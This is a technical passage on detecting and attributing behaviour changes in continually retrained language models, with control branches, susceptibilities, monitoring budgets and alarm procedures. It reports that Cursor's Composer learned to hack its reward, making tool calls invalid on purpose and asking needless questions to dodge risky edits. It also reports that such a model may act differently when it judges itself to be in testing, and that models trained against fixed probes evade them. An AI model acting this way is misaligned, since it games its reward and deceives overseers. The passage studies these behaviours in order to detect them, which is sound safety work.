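### How early a warning can come

The lead time depends mostly on whether the analyst knows what might replace the mechanism. In Singh and colleagues' two-layer network, in-context learning and the hybrid strategy coexisted from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences, or about 530,000 steps at 32 sequences a step. With a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, an analyst would have about 530 readings in which to see the swapped-label score fall. The training loss would have given no warning. But someone had to think of the swapped-label test first, and for most abilities nobody knows what the competing strategy would be.

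For a known function, the size of the model's preference gives an earlier warning than its accuracy. Suppose the agreement gaps on 192 items are normally distributed with a mean of 3.48 and a standard deviation of 2. About 96 per cent of the gaps are then above zero, which means the model gets those items right. If the mean falls to 3.0, accuracy falls only to about 93 per cent. Between two independent readings, the mean gap changes by 2.4 standard errors and accuracy by 1.1, so an alarm on the gap would go off much sooner. Analysts can also track the difference in log probability between refusing and complying to detect a change before the refusal rate moves.

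Some learned mechanisms may be lost without warning. In Ma's networks, the length of the loss gradient rose by 7.1 on average between the last good checkpoint and the first bad one, but by only 0.02 over matching stretches without a retreat. This signal was clear, but it came with the retreat, not before it. The networks' confidence gave no better warning, because at the moment of retreat they were still confident about some outputs they now got wrong.

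The retreats were also short. In the main set of runs, Ma saved a checkpoint every ten updates. Of the runs in retreat at epoch 100, only 38 per cent were still in retreat 500 updates later. A developer who saved every 1,000 steps could miss an entire retreat and recovery, or could save, test and ship the model during a retreat. If large models behave similarly, the most useful precaution is to run the safety probes on the exact weights about to ship, even when the checkpoints before and after them have passed.

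## Separating the effect of new data from development that would have happened anyway

In Pythia-1B, the circuit for subject–verb agreement moved from one attention head to another while the data mix stayed the same. If the developers had added a new source of text shortly before the move, an analyst could easily have attributed the move to that source. Knowing the cause matters because a developer can remove a bad source but can do little about a change that further training would have brought anyway.

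Suppose a developer takes a checkpoint with score $S_0$ and trains it for 10,000 steps on a new mix, reaching $S_{\text{new}}$. Let $S_{\text{old}}$ be the score the same checkpoint would have reached after 10,000 steps on the old mix, with the same learning rates, batch size and optimiser state. Then

$$S_{\text{new}} - S_0 = (S_{\text{new}} - S_{\text{old}}) + (S_{\text{old}} - S_0)$$

Data-driven change is $S_{\text{new}} - S_{\text{old}}$, and intrinsic development is $S_{\text{old}} - S_0$. The main run never produces $S_{\text{old}}$, so the analyst has to produce it separately or estimate it.

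### What the record of one run leaves open

A single run supplies only $S_0$ and $S_{\text{new}}$, which fit any split between the effect of the new data and that of continued training. Extending the earlier trend doesn't reliably separate the two, because a trend can change even when the data doesn't. In-context learning in Singh and colleagues' networks, for example, rose, peaked and then disappeared without any change in the data. Suppose the last three checkpoints before the new mix scored 0.84, 0.82 and 0.80, so a straight line predicts 0.78 for the next one. If the model actually scores 0.65, attributing the 0.13 shortfall to the new data assumes that the decline would otherwise have stayed linear.

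The learning rate often changes along with the data. In Marin's run, time, data and learning rate all changed together, and on OpenCoder's annealing branch, data and learning rate did. More frequent checkpoints would show more precisely when the model changed, but not which of the three caused the change.

### Control branches

A control branch produces $S_{\text{old}}$ directly. The developer starts a second run from the same checkpoint, restores the optimiser state, and trains on the old mix with the main run's learning-rate schedule. The branch needs fresh text, because repeating documents that the model has already seen would cause more memorisation than in the main run.

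Suppose the score falls from 0.80 to 0.65 on the main branch and to 0.74 on the control. The new data then account for 0.09 of the fall and continued training for 0.06. If the control is as long as the update, it doubles the compute for that stretch of training. The developer can wait to see whether a score moves before running it, provided they kept the checkpoint, the optimiser state and enough unused text.

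Each score comes from a single run, and a different data order would have changed it slightly. Repeating both branches with different orders makes it possible to estimate this variation. Suppose three main branches score 0.63, 0.65 and 0.67, and three controls score 0.72, 0.74 and 0.76. The average difference is still 0.09, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.045 to 0.135.

The 0.06 is less reliable because it also depends on the starting score. If the starting checkpoint was unannealed, its weights may have bounced to a point that scored unusually well. If several short continuations from it averaged 0.78 instead of 0.80, continued training would explain only 0.04 of the fall, and the other 0.02 would be luck. The 0.09 doesn't have this problem, because both branches start from the same weights.

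### How long a branch stays informative

Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, measured how quickly chance differences build up between branches. Truong ran three pairs of branches from each of 114 checkpoints of a one-layer transformer learning addition modulo 97. Both branches in a pair started from the same weights and optimiser state and saw identical batches, but one had triple the weight decay for its first 200 steps. The response was the difference in the logarithm of their test losses.

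After 500 steps, leaving out differences between whole runs, 93 per cent of the variance in the responses came from differences between checkpoints and 7 per cent from chance differences between repeats from one checkpoint. The checkpoints' share fell to 59 per cent after 1,000 steps and 53 per cent after 2,000, so long branches need more repeats than short ones. Truong changed the weight decay rather than the data, and the step counts will not carry over to language models, but the paired design does. When the data mix changes, the two branches cannot see identical batches, but they can share the documents from sources that appear in both mixes.

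Truong also ran one control branch twice from the same seed at three checkpoints and required the weights, optimiser state and outputs to match bit for bit. Two runs that have diverged can round to the same accuracy, so comparing accuracy would not have been enough. Without this check, differences caused by the hardware could be mistaken for differences between branches.

The control should branch from the checkpoint under study, because a checkpoint from another run may respond differently to the same update even if its loss and internal statistics are similar. Truong tested this kind of matching using 15 statistics of the weights, activations and gradients. Within a run, they helped predict how a checkpoint would respond. Across runs, they seemed to improve the choice of a matching checkpoint by 16 per cent over weight norm and loss alone. But 30 per cent of placebo versions, in which Truong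 had shuffled the informative part of the statistics between runs, did at least as well.

### When the two causes interact

How much of a change an analyst attributes to new data rather than continued training depends on when they compare the branches. Suppose a model would have lost an ability after 20,000 steps on the old mix, and the new data bring the loss forward to step 5,000. At step 10,000 only the branch with new data has lost the ability, so the analyst would attribute the whole loss to the data, but by step 30,000 both branches have lost it and the analyst would find no effect. It is better to report the difference between branches at several points than only at the end.

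The learning rate can also interact with the data. If both changed during the update, the analyst needs four branches to see how much each contributed. In this invented example, all four start from the checkpoint that scored 0.80.

| | Old mix | New mix | Fall due to the new mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate constant | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.02 |
| Learning rate lowered | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.09 |

The new mix does little harm unless the rate falls too. An analyst who compared the main run with a constant-rate control would have attributed a difference of 0.12 to the new data.

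Delayed effects are harder to catch. If January's data start a decline that takes months to appear, February's control already contains January's data. The decline then appears in both February branches, and the analyst attributes it to continued training. Comparison with a control kept on the old mix since before January would reveal the mistake, but chance differences accumulate over such a long branch. This comparison also measures the combined effect of all the updates since the branch began, whereas comparison with February's control measures only the effect of the latest update.

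### What the new data displace

A new data source displaces some of the old text, so the model may forget some of what it learned earlier. *How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures this kind of forgetting. The researchers built a dataset of facts about 1,000 concepts, with real relations such as "a dog can run" but made-up names. They trained GPT-2 Large on these facts and then on unrelated biographies, and measured forgetting as the drop in the model's logit for the right answer during the second stage.

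Forgetting varied widely between concepts, and concepts the model had learned more strongly tended to fade more. For each concept, Yao and colleagues extracted the smallest circuit that preserved at least 70 per cent of the model's performance on it. Circuit density correlated with both the strength of learning (0.45) and the amount of forgetting (0.46), while correlations for random graphs were below 0.08. During the second stage, circuit density rose briefly before declining, so an analyst who measured it only at the start could mistake the beginning of forgetting for further learning.

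Their forgetting score is a before-and-after difference, so it includes any change that further training on the original facts would have caused. Another experiment suggests that much of the forgetting came from the absence of the old data. The researchers taught GPT-2 Large recent real-world facts, then trained it on the biographies with or without replaying some of the earlier material. Without replay, accuracy on the facts ended at 1.9 per cent. Replaying randomly chosen material at ratios of 0.01 and 0.10 raised it to 11.8 and 60.9 per cent respectively. Replaying the concepts with the densest circuits at the same ratios raised it to 22.5 and 69.2 per cent.

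A developer can separate displacement from the content of the new source by adding a third branch that replaces the new source with unrelated filler. Yao and colleagues used a similar control to test whether learning one type of fact helps with another. They first trained some models on facts about categories and others on biographies for the same number of steps, then trained both groups on facts about synonyms and antonyms. Training on category facts first improved the final logit by 64 per cent relative to training on biographies first. The equal number of steps controls for training length, and the biographies serve as an irrelevant first stage.

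New material can also interfere with an ability the model is still learning. When GPT-2 Large learned a target concept together with the 100 most closely related concepts, it gave the right answer an average probability of 0.58, compared with 0.76 when the other concepts were the 100 least related. In the larger LLaMA-3.1-8B, the gap appeared early, peaked midway and then narrowed as every group approached the maximum, so a single comparison late in training would have understated the effect of related data.

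### Replaying an update without one source

If the new data made the model worse, the developer can look for the source responsible by returning to the checkpoint before the update and repeating the update with one source removed, replacing it with old text to keep the number of steps the same. Suppose the new mix added forum posts and code. The full update scores 0.65, the update without forum posts 0.71, the update without code 0.66, and the control without either 0.74.

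Adding only forum posts therefore worsens the result by 0.08 and adding only code worsens it by 0.03, but adding both worsens it by 0.09, not 0.11. Either source alone would have caused the overlapping 0.02. Removing only the forum posts recovers 0.06 and removing only the code recovers 0.01, so the two removals together miss that overlap. With many sources, the developer can't test every combination, but can keep the number of replays manageable by testing groups and then splitting the harmful one.

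The effect of a source also depends on when the model sees it. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) removed single examples from the training of a small network, either throughout or only during a short window. Removing an example did the most damage in the window where their estimate of its influence peaked. In a small language model, extra weight on texts with repeated patterns sped up the formation of the induction circuit much more when they added it as the circuit began to form than when they added it earlier. A source that is harmless at one point in training could therefore be harmful later, so a replay has to include it at the point where the model originally saw it.

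### Difference-in-differences without a new run

When a developer can't afford branches, the order in which the model saw its data can supply a weaker comparison. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, used it to estimate how much training on a text improves a model's prediction of that same text. They compared texts the model had trained on at a known step with texts it never trained on. If $Y$ is the average log probability of a group of texts, the estimate is

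$$(Y^{\text{seen}}_{\text{after}} - Y^{\text{seen}}_{\text{before}}) - (Y^{\text{unseen}}_{\text{after}} - Y^{\text{unseen}}_{\text{before}})$$

Subtracting the change on unseen texts from the change on seen texts removes the improvement that training brings to all text. This is valid if both groups would have improved equally had the model not trained on the seen texts (the parallel trends assumption), and if training on a text has no effect before it happens.

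Lesci and colleagues applied this to the Pythia models, using about 14,000 training texts, 2,000 unseen texts and 96 checkpoints. Texts left the strongest immediate trace early in training, when the learning rate was high. Many of those traces had faded by the end of the first pass through the data, when the models remembered the most recent texts best. The researchers suspect that large updates overwrite older information. Their results fit this, but the learning rate fell as training went on, so the data can't separate its effect from that of time.

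The method can measure the effect of a new data source only if the comparison group is chosen carefully. Suppose a developer adds a legal corpus but holds back a random portion of it. After the update, the log probability per token has risen by 0.30 on the legal texts used in training, 0.24 on the held-back legal texts, and 0.02 on unseen texts from the old mix. The difference between the two legal groups, 0.06, is memorisation. The random split makes the parallel trends assumption safe for this comparison, but the subtraction removes nearly everything the model learned about law, because that knowledge helps with both groups. The difference between the held-back legal texts and the old mix, 0.22, measures general learning from the new corpus only if log probability on legal texts would have risen as little as on the old mix without that corpus.

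The same reasoning works for a safety score. If the refusal rate on coding requests fell by 0.15 after an update that added code, and the rate on medical requests fell by 0.06, the code's estimated effect is a drop of 0.09. This understates the effect if the new code also weakened medical refusals. The estimate also assumes that the two rates would have changed equally without the code, which an analyst can partly check by testing whether they moved in parallel before the update.

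### Susceptibilities

It would be cheaper still to predict the effect of new data without training on them. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, define a quantity for this, the susceptibility, which measures how an average over nearby weights responds to a small shift in the data. Let $\phi$ be any quantity that depends on the weights, such as a probe score. Let $L$ be the loss on the current mix and $L'$ the loss on the new text, and let $\delta$ be the share of new text in the mix. With $t$ for $n\beta$, as in the LLC estimator, the definition and the main result are

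$$\chi = \frac{1}{t}\,\frac{d\langle\phi\rangle_\delta}{d\delta}\Big|_{\delta=0} = -\operatorname{Cov}(\phi,\; L' - L)$$

where $\langle\phi\rangle_\delta$ is the average of $\phi$ over the posterior for the mix with share $\delta$, and the covariance runs over the posterior for the current mix. The result follows from how the posterior changes. Adding a share $\delta$ of new text multiplies the probability of each setting of the weights by $\exp(-t\delta(L'-L))$, before rescaling. Settings that do better on the new text gain probability, and the average of $\phi$ moves towards their values.

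The analyst can therefore sample once around the checkpoint with SGLD, record the score and both losses at each sampled set of weights, and calculate the covariance. Several candidate sources can share the same samples. Because of the $1/t$ in the definition, the predicted change in the score is $t\,\delta\,\chi$. Papers differ on this factor, and *Patterning* (2026) omits the factors of $n\beta$ from the relation, so the analyst needs to check the scale before comparing two sets of published values.

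To check the formula with a single weight $w$, let the current loss be $L = w^2/2$ and the loss on new text be $L' = (w-1)^2/2$, and take $\phi = w$. Without a tether, the sampled weights have variance $1/t$ and $L'-L = \tfrac12 - w$, so $\chi = 1/t$. If new text has a 0.1 share of the mixed loss, the predicted shift is $t \times 0.1 \times 1/t = 0.1$, which is correct because the mixed loss has its minimum at $w = 0.1$. Omitting the factor of $t$ would give 0.0033 at $t = 30$.

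The prediction is a first-order estimate, so it is accurate only for small shifts. If the new loss is nine times as steep, $9(w-1)^2/2$, the minimum moves to 0.083 when the share of new data is 0.01, close to the predicted 0.09. When the share is one half, it moves to 0.9, while the prediction is 4.5. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) notes that one can also estimate the response at mixes other than the training mix. An analyst could therefore divide a large shift into small steps and add up the results, but would need samples at each intermediate mix.

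The theory also assumes local equilibrium, meaning that the weights near the checkpoint already follow the posterior for the current data. Baker and colleagues centre their sampler on a local minimum of the loss. At equilibrium, nothing changes until the data change, so the theory assumes there is no intrinsic development. In the running example, a susceptibility could at best predict the fall of 0.09, but not the 0.06.

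Away from a minimum, the sampler's settings start to determine the answer. On a flat slope, if $g$ and $g'$ are the gradients of the old and new losses and $\gamma$ is the strength of the tether, the predicted movement of the weights is

$$-\delta\,\frac{t}{\gamma}\,(g' - g)$$

Plain gradient descent would move the weights in the same direction, by an amount that depends on the learning rate and the number of steps. With $t = 30$ and $\gamma = 100$, the prediction matches 30 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, and doubling $\gamma$ reduces that to 15 steps. The direction may still be informative on a moving model, but the size depends on $\gamma$, which the analyst chose for other reasons. Even in the bowl, the formula doesn't account for training time. At a learning rate of 0.01, the weight covers only 63 per cent of the predicted distance in the first 100 steps.

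Baker and colleagues tested susceptibilities on Hoogland and colleagues' two-layer language model. In all four training runs they examined, the pattern of responses across the model's attention heads separated the induction circuit from the other heads. Baker and colleagues warn that the effect of the SGLD settings on the estimates is poorly understood. The estimates also go out of date as the model trains. Wang and colleagues recomputed them at four points in the embryology study of the same model and found rapid changes between steps 900 and 9,000.

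The strongest test of the predictions against actual retraining used a reward model with 9 billion parameters. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) tried to stop the model from favouring long, heavily formatted answers. They calculated how each of about 75,000 training examples affected three benchmark losses, reweighted the examples accordingly, and trained again. Accuracy on the benchmark items where style pointed to the wrong answer rose by 14.2 percentage points, averaged over five seeds, so the predictions were right in direction at a useful scale. However, the researchers tuned the strength of the reweighting by trial because it was too large for the first-order theory to be reliable. The reweighting also lowered accuracy by 44 percentage points on one group of easy safety items, which the three targeted losses did not distinguish. They traced this side effect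 to a small class of training examples and confirmed the diagnosis by ablation.

### Attribution over the course of training

Data attribution estimates how individual training examples affect a model's behaviour. Lee and colleagues use a close relative of the susceptibility, the Bayesian influence function, which is minus the covariance between an example's loss and the quantity of interest. Unlike older influence functions, which require the model to be at a single stable minimum, it can be calculated at any checkpoint. It can also estimate the effect of introducing text the model has not yet seen, so developers can screen a candidate source before an update.

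Influence is predicted to change sharply near a phase transition. Suppose the posterior is split between two solutions, with shares $\pi$ and $1-\pi$. If the solutions differ by $a$ in their loss on one text and by $b$ in their loss on another, the split adds $\pi(1-\pi)ab$ to the covariance between the two losses. With $a = 0.4$ and $b = 0.6$, this term is 0.06 when the shares are equal but only 0.0024 when one solution has a 99 per cent share. Influence can therefore peak in the middle of a transition, with the largest peaks for texts on which the two solutions' losses differ most.

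In a small network that learned the properties of eight living things, the example "dog" first helped the network learn "sparrow" because it was learning to tell animals from plants. Later, the same example made "sparrow" harder to learn because the network was learning to tell mammals from birds. In Pythia models, the influence of repeated patterns on one another began to grow around step 128, peaked near step 30,000 and then declined. A single influence score for a whole run could be near zero because such helpful and harmful periods cancel out.

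The estimates matched the results of removing examples in the small network. However, Lee and colleagues show results for the sampler settings that matched best, and a developer with a large model has no removal results to tune against. Lee and colleagues also say the main theoretical problem is the gap between Bayesian learning and the non-equilibrium behaviour of real training. The formula can be evaluated at any checkpoint, but it may be inaccurate while the model is still changing. For now, influence estimates are better for choosing which sources to remove in a replay than for replacing the replay.

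### When the model shapes its own data

The definition of an unchanged data mix doesn't work for a product that learns from its users, such as CodeBot, because a change in the product's behaviour changes the next batch of data. A control trained on last month's conversations removes this feedback, so if we compare it with the main branch, we attribute the feedback's whole effect to new data, even though part of it began with the model.

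Suppose an outside event, such as a wave of unusual requests, lowers a score by 0.02, and each fall changes users' behaviour enough for the next update to cause another fall half as large. The falls of 0.02, 0.01, 0.005 and so on add up to 0.04, twice the original effect. If each fall were instead 1.1 times the previous one, the total after ten updates would be 0.32. The same event could do a little harm or a lot depending on the strength of this feedback loop, so the developer needs to measure that strength separately.

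To separate the effect of new data from development that would have happened anyway, a developer can keep serving an older version to a small random share of users and save the conversations from both groups. The developer then trains three branches from one checkpoint for the same number of steps.

| Training data | Score |
|---|---|
| Last month's conversations with the old version | 0.74 |
| This month's conversations with the old version | 0.70 |
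| This month's conversations with the current version | 0.65 |

The score starts at 0.80. Continued training lowers it by 0.06, changes in the outside world by 0.04, and the current version's influence on its users by 0.05. The two groups of users may stop being comparable if they talk to each other or if people who dislike one version leave. The design also requires the older version to remain safe enough to serve.

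Reweighting old conversations with Elliott and colleagues' correction for changing policies might remove the need to serve two versions. If users react in the same way to the same reply, the weights depend only on the two versions' probabilities for each reply. But the weights multiply over a conversation, so if each turn preserves 90 per cent of the effective amount of data, a 20-turn conversation preserves 12 per cent. The weights also can't correct for users who would never have started a conversation with the new version.

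Susceptibilities would need a similar adjustment, because they treat the shift in data as imposed from outside. In the simple loop above, the full response is the outside effect divided by one minus the strength of the loop, or $0.02/(1-0.5) = 0.04$. A small error in the strength matters much more near 1 than at 0.5. If the strength is estimated as 0.9 when it is really 0.95, the predicted fall will be half the true one.

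## Running the analysis as a routine

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, already retrains its coding model, Composer, on users' reactions. It can ship a new version as often as every five hours, according to *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a company post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues. The course publisher Daily Dose of Data Science dates the post to March 2026. The post describes one cycle as follows.

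1. Software in the editor records how users respond to the current version, over billions of tokens of interaction.
2. A data pipeline turns the responses into rewards, which are numerical scores for what the model did.
3. Reinforcement learning changes the weights so that actions with high rewards become more likely.
4. Cursor runs the new version through its test suites, including its own benchmark, CursorBench.
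5. If nothing has become significantly worse, Cursor deploys the new version and starts collecting responses to it.

The speed keeps the training data on-policy, meaning that it comes from the model being trained. In an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users, the updated Composer 1.5's edits stayed in users' code 2.28 per cent more often, and users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. These results are weak evidence of improvement if the same reactions feed into the reward, as seems likely, because the test then measures what the training optimised.

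Composer also learned to hack its reward, scoring well without doing what the designers wanted. Cursor originally threw out training examples in which a tool call (a request to read a file or run a command) was invalid. Composer therefore learned to make invalid calls deliberately on tasks it would probably fail, because it then received no penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples. Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because the reward didn't punish it for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed the change through monitoring and adjusted the reward.

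Jackson and colleagues argue that hacks are less likely to succeed in live use because real users complain about behavior that might score well on a benchmark. But those complaints help only if they affect the reward, and Cursor's pipeline was discarding the broken calls.

Federico Cassano, Cursor's research lead on Composer 2, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one and then behaves differently. Tests before release can therefore miss how such a model behaves in real use, so its probe set should include recorded real sessions, and some checks should run on live traffic.

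### What an internal measure could have caught

Reinforcement learning strengthens actions that the model has already tried, so both hacks must have appeared in Composer's outputs, at least rarely, before training made them common. If a task takes 50,000 tokens, a billion tokens cover 20,000 tasks, and a behaviour that occurs in one task in a thousand appears about 20 times. For the broken tool calls, it would have been enough to count the discarded examples and split the count by how often earlier versions failed on similar tasks.

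The needless questions are harder to judge because a question is sometimes the right response. A fall in activity isn't necessarily a fault either. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe an earlier loop for a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25 and showing nothing earns zero. If users would accept a suggestion with probability $p$, its expected reward is

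$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so the model should stay silent whenever $p$ is below 25 per cent. The retrained model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore stayed about the same (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), and the fall in activity was an improvement. An analyst who plots activity should plot accepted work beside it.

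Two probes on the model's internals might have caught the needless questions earlier, one trained to predict whether users will reject the edit the model is about to make and the other to predict whether the request is ambiguous. If questions became more closely tied to the first probe while ambiguity stayed the same, the model would be asking them to avoid risk, even if the total number of questions still looked normal. Cursor reports no such measurement, and someone would have had to suspect the behaviour before training the probes. A classifier that reads only the request might do as well as the probes.

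### Which checks fit into five hours

A check can hold back a release only if its result arrives before the next version. The routine below therefore lists checks in order of how long they take on a model with 7 billion weights.

| When | What to measure | Time to a result |
|---|---|---|
| Every version | Behaviour counts from live logs, probe-set scores by type of item, frozen probes and dictionary | About 1 hour |
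| One version a week, and any version that triggers an alarm | Replies and logits compared with last week's version and the anchor | About 1 hour |
| Monthly | LLC of the weekly versions; crosscoder on the anchor, last month's version and this month's | 3.5 hours for an LLC, 3.5 days for a crosscoder |
| Monthly, and after a confirmed alarm | Control branches and replays of single updates | At least one update |

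By the time the crosscoder finishes, users are on a model about 17 versions newer than the one it analyzed, so it can't stop a bad release. It can find changes that the hourly checks miss, and the analyst should turn each of these into a probe or a new group of prompts that runs on every version.

The cheapest check uses log probabilities. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends a model the letter "x", asks for one token of output and records the log probabilities of the top candidates. The test repeats this, averages each token's values, and checks whether the averages differ between two dates by more than chance. Running it hourly would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. It detected changes as small as one step of fine-tuning, but often missed small updates made with LoRA, a method that trains only a small add-on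 to the weights.

A developer who changes the weights every five hours already expects this test to raise an alarm after each update, but can use it to confirm that the servers are running the version that passed the checks and that nothing changed between updates. Outsiders can use it to learn when to run their own comparisons. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 public model endpoints for over four months and found 37 suspected changes. Two providers replied to their questions, but neither would give details.

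Average entropy on the probe set is another candidate, and measuring it takes only a run over that set. Entropy measures how spread out the model's next-token probabilities are. *SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2026) names entropy collapse, in which the model keeps making the same choices, as a problem of long reinforcement learning runs. The average entropy would show such a collapse.

*Dead-Direction Signatures* (Shirodkar and Narayanan, 2026) offers a possible stand-in for the LLC. It estimates degeneracy from the smallest singular value of a layer's activations, which takes one forward pass and some linear algebra. On small networks with known answers, the estimates ranked the networks almost correctly, but so did a crude measure of network size. On the one small transformer tested, the measure didn't change at the predicted rate during training. For now, it is worth logging but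 shouldn't trigger alarms.

### A month's compute for a 7-billion-weight model

A 30-day month has 144 versions. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) lists A100 GPUs at $1.39 to $1.79 an hour in November 2025. The budget uses the highest of these prices and assumes $4 an hour for the newer H200.

| Item | Monthly quantity | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Probe set on every version and on the anchor | 288 A100-hours | $516 |
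| Language model comparing replies | 12 comparisons at $44 | $528 |
| LLC estimates | 35 H200-hours | $140 |
| Crosscoder with three seeds | 252 A100-hours | $451 |
| Total | | $1,635 |

The first line assumes one A100-hour for each run of the probe set. The 12 comparisons are four weekly ones and eight that follow alarms. Under the cumulative-sum rule, 50 metrics would raise about eight alarms by chance. The price per comparison comes from *Insights Generator* (2026), where five systems that read batches of AI agents' transcripts cost $5 to $44 per run on average and took 15 to 48 minutes. Reading pairs of replies is a different task, so the budget uses the top of the price range.

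*Compressibility Measures Complexity* reports 3.5 hours on an H200 for one LLC estimate of Pythia-6.9B. The budget covers ten such estimates, with two seeds for each of four weekly versions and the anchor. For the crosscoder, the budget is seven times the 12 hours that *Crosscoding Through Time* needed for three checkpoints of a billion-weight model. That is probably too much, since a crosscoder's size depends on the width of the activations, not the number of weights.

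The LLC cost is the least certain. The 3.5-hour estimate used 400 sampling steps, while Shirodkar and Narayanan cite recommendations of 10,000 to a million. At 10,000 steps, the LLC cost would rise to $3,500 and the total to about $5,000. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* also reports LLC values only in the hundreds for models with up to billions of weights, and lists these unrealistic values among the method's serious problems. An analyst with a smaller budget should cut LLC estimation first.

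Developers can best count control branches as a share of training compute. To test whether one update caused a change, the developer runs that update three times unchanged and three times with the suspected cause removed. One of the six runs already exists, so the test adds five runs, or 3.5 per cent of a month's updates. One planned test and two after confirmed alarms would add about 10 per cent, which on a large model would probably far exceed everything in the table.

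If GPU costs grew in proportion to the number of weights, the table's total for a model 100 times larger would be about $111,000 a month. The largest model with an LLC estimate in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* is Pythia-6.9B, so the method is probably untested at 100 times that size.

### What to store

An alarm is useful only if the developer can trace it to an update and run that update again. For each version, the developer should keep:

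- the weights and the optimiser state;
- the batch of conversations and rewards used in the update, including every discarded example and the reason for discarding it;
- the code that computed the reward, the learning rate and the random seeds;
- the version of the probe set, the detectors and their alarm limits;
- the software and hardware that served the model.

Each version of the 7-billion-weight model takes 70 gigabytes, with 2 bytes for each weight and another 8 for the optimiser's two running averages. A month's versions take about 10 terabytes. After the monthly checks, the developer can keep one version a week, or about 3.6 terabytes a year, and recreate any other by replaying at most 33 stored updates. Replaying gives the same weights only if training is deterministic, which the developer can check with Truong's bit-for-bit test.

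Suppose the monthly crosscoder shows a feature that last month's version lacked. If the feature appeared suddenly and stayed, the analyst can measure it in the middle version, discard the half of the month that can't contain the change, and repeat. Eight measurements are enough to find the responsible update among 144. If the feature grew slowly, no single update is responsible, and the record should give a range.

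The stored batch also lets the developer cleanly replay an update. The model version that entered the update produced its data, so a replay from that checkpoint stays on-policy even if the developer removes a source or changes the reward. A replay over several updates loses this property, so the control needs its own group of users.

### Planting changes and counting what the routine finds

If a routine has raised no alarm for three months, the model may be stable or the routine may be missing changes. The developer can check by altering the model on purpose. Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark, TinyChange, that makes 58 altered copies of a model by fine-tuning, deleting weights or adding noise. The strength of each change doubles from one copy to the next, so the results show the smallest change a method can detect. Across 290 copies of five models, their own test reached an AUC of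 0.915. A test on 100 algebra questions reached 0.878, at about $332 a year.

Planted copies test the routine better if they are fine-tuned, at several strengths, to ask needless questions before risky edits, to break tool calls on hard tasks or to refuse less on one topic. These alterations are closer than random noise to the changes a developer fears. A colleague should slip the copies into the queue of versions without telling the analysts. If the routine finds 17 of 20, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 62 to 97 per cent, so the developer needs more copies before claiming a detection rate. The result will probably also overstate how well the routine works on ordinary versions, because Kempf and colleagues' methods did much better on altered models than on two ordinary releases.

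The same queue should also contain unchanged versions. If the analysts receive the same weights under a new name 60 times and never raise an alarm, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 5 per cent. Short continuations of one checkpoint are a harder test because their weights have fluctuated. Wilam's artificial settings provided a similar test of a rule that dates the end of a change.

LLC estimation can be rehearsed on the deep linear networks that Hitchcock and Hoogland used, whose LLCs are known, or on small transformers, which take little compute. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) puts LLC estimation at about one TPU-hour for a whole training run.

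The developer should repeat these tests as the model changes. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that developers calibrate monitors on the released checkpoint, so a limit that suited the March version may be wrong by June.

### Renewing the probe set

Probe sets become less useful over time because new products bring new kinds of request, and prompts can leak into the training data if staff run them through the live product. But in OpenCoder, changing the mix of prompts moved the readings by more than two noise units, so simply swapping the set would create a false jump in the readings.

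With stored weights, the analyst can run new test items on the old weekly versions too, which gives those items a history. Doing this for a year of weekly versions takes 52 A100-hours, or about $93. The analyst should keep a fixed core of old items indefinitely and plot the new ones as a separate line. Adding a constant to make the two lines meet would be wrong unless both groups of items respond equally to every change in the model. Some items should stay out of the live product. If scores on those items fall while scores on the others hold, the model has probably learned the others.

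### Acting on an alarm

The first response to an alarm is to measure the same weights again, together with the anchor, while users stay on the previous version. This delays the release by one cycle at most. Eight alarms a month would hold up about one version in 18, which is few enough to make the hold automatic.

If the alarm holds up after checking, the developer has to choose between reverting and continuing. Switching users back to an older version is quick, but reverting the training loses every update since then, which is about 80 hours of learning for 16 versions. Reverting also leaves the cause in place. If Cursor had restored an older Composer without changing the reward, training would probably have produced the broken calls again. The developer should pause learning, replay the suspected update to find the cause, fix it, and then resume with fresh conversations, because conversations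 with the faulty version are no longer on-policy. Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend that continually learning systems include circuit-breakers that pause or roll back learning.

The developer should decide in advance who may override a hold. An engineer who is judged on shipping improvements has a reason to dismiss an alarm. That engineer could release a version after a repeat measurement shows nothing, but a confirmed safety alarm should need the agreement of somebody outside the product team. Whoever decides should record the reason, so that the developer can later use the planted changes to check how often such reasons were wrong.

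### Keeping monitors out of training

One quick response to an alarm is to add the monitor's score to the reward. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tested this on models with 7 to 14 billion weights, using probes for harmfulness and dishonesty as the training signal. When the probe stayed fixed, the models soon learned to satisfy it while keeping the unwanted behaviour. When the researchers refitted the probe throughout training, the behaviour improved, and a freshly trained probe could still detect the property from the activations about as well as before.

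Written reasoning carries a similar risk. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) cites work by Bowen Baker and colleagues in which training against a monitor of the model's reasoning could leave the bad behaviour in place and make it harder to detect.

The results with refitted probes are encouraging, but they come from short fine-tuning runs on single traits, and a live product may be updated more than a thousand times a year. It is safer to keep some detectors out of both the reward and the selection of training data. Once a developer has used a detector as a training signal, its readings are no longer independent evidence, and the developer needs a new one.

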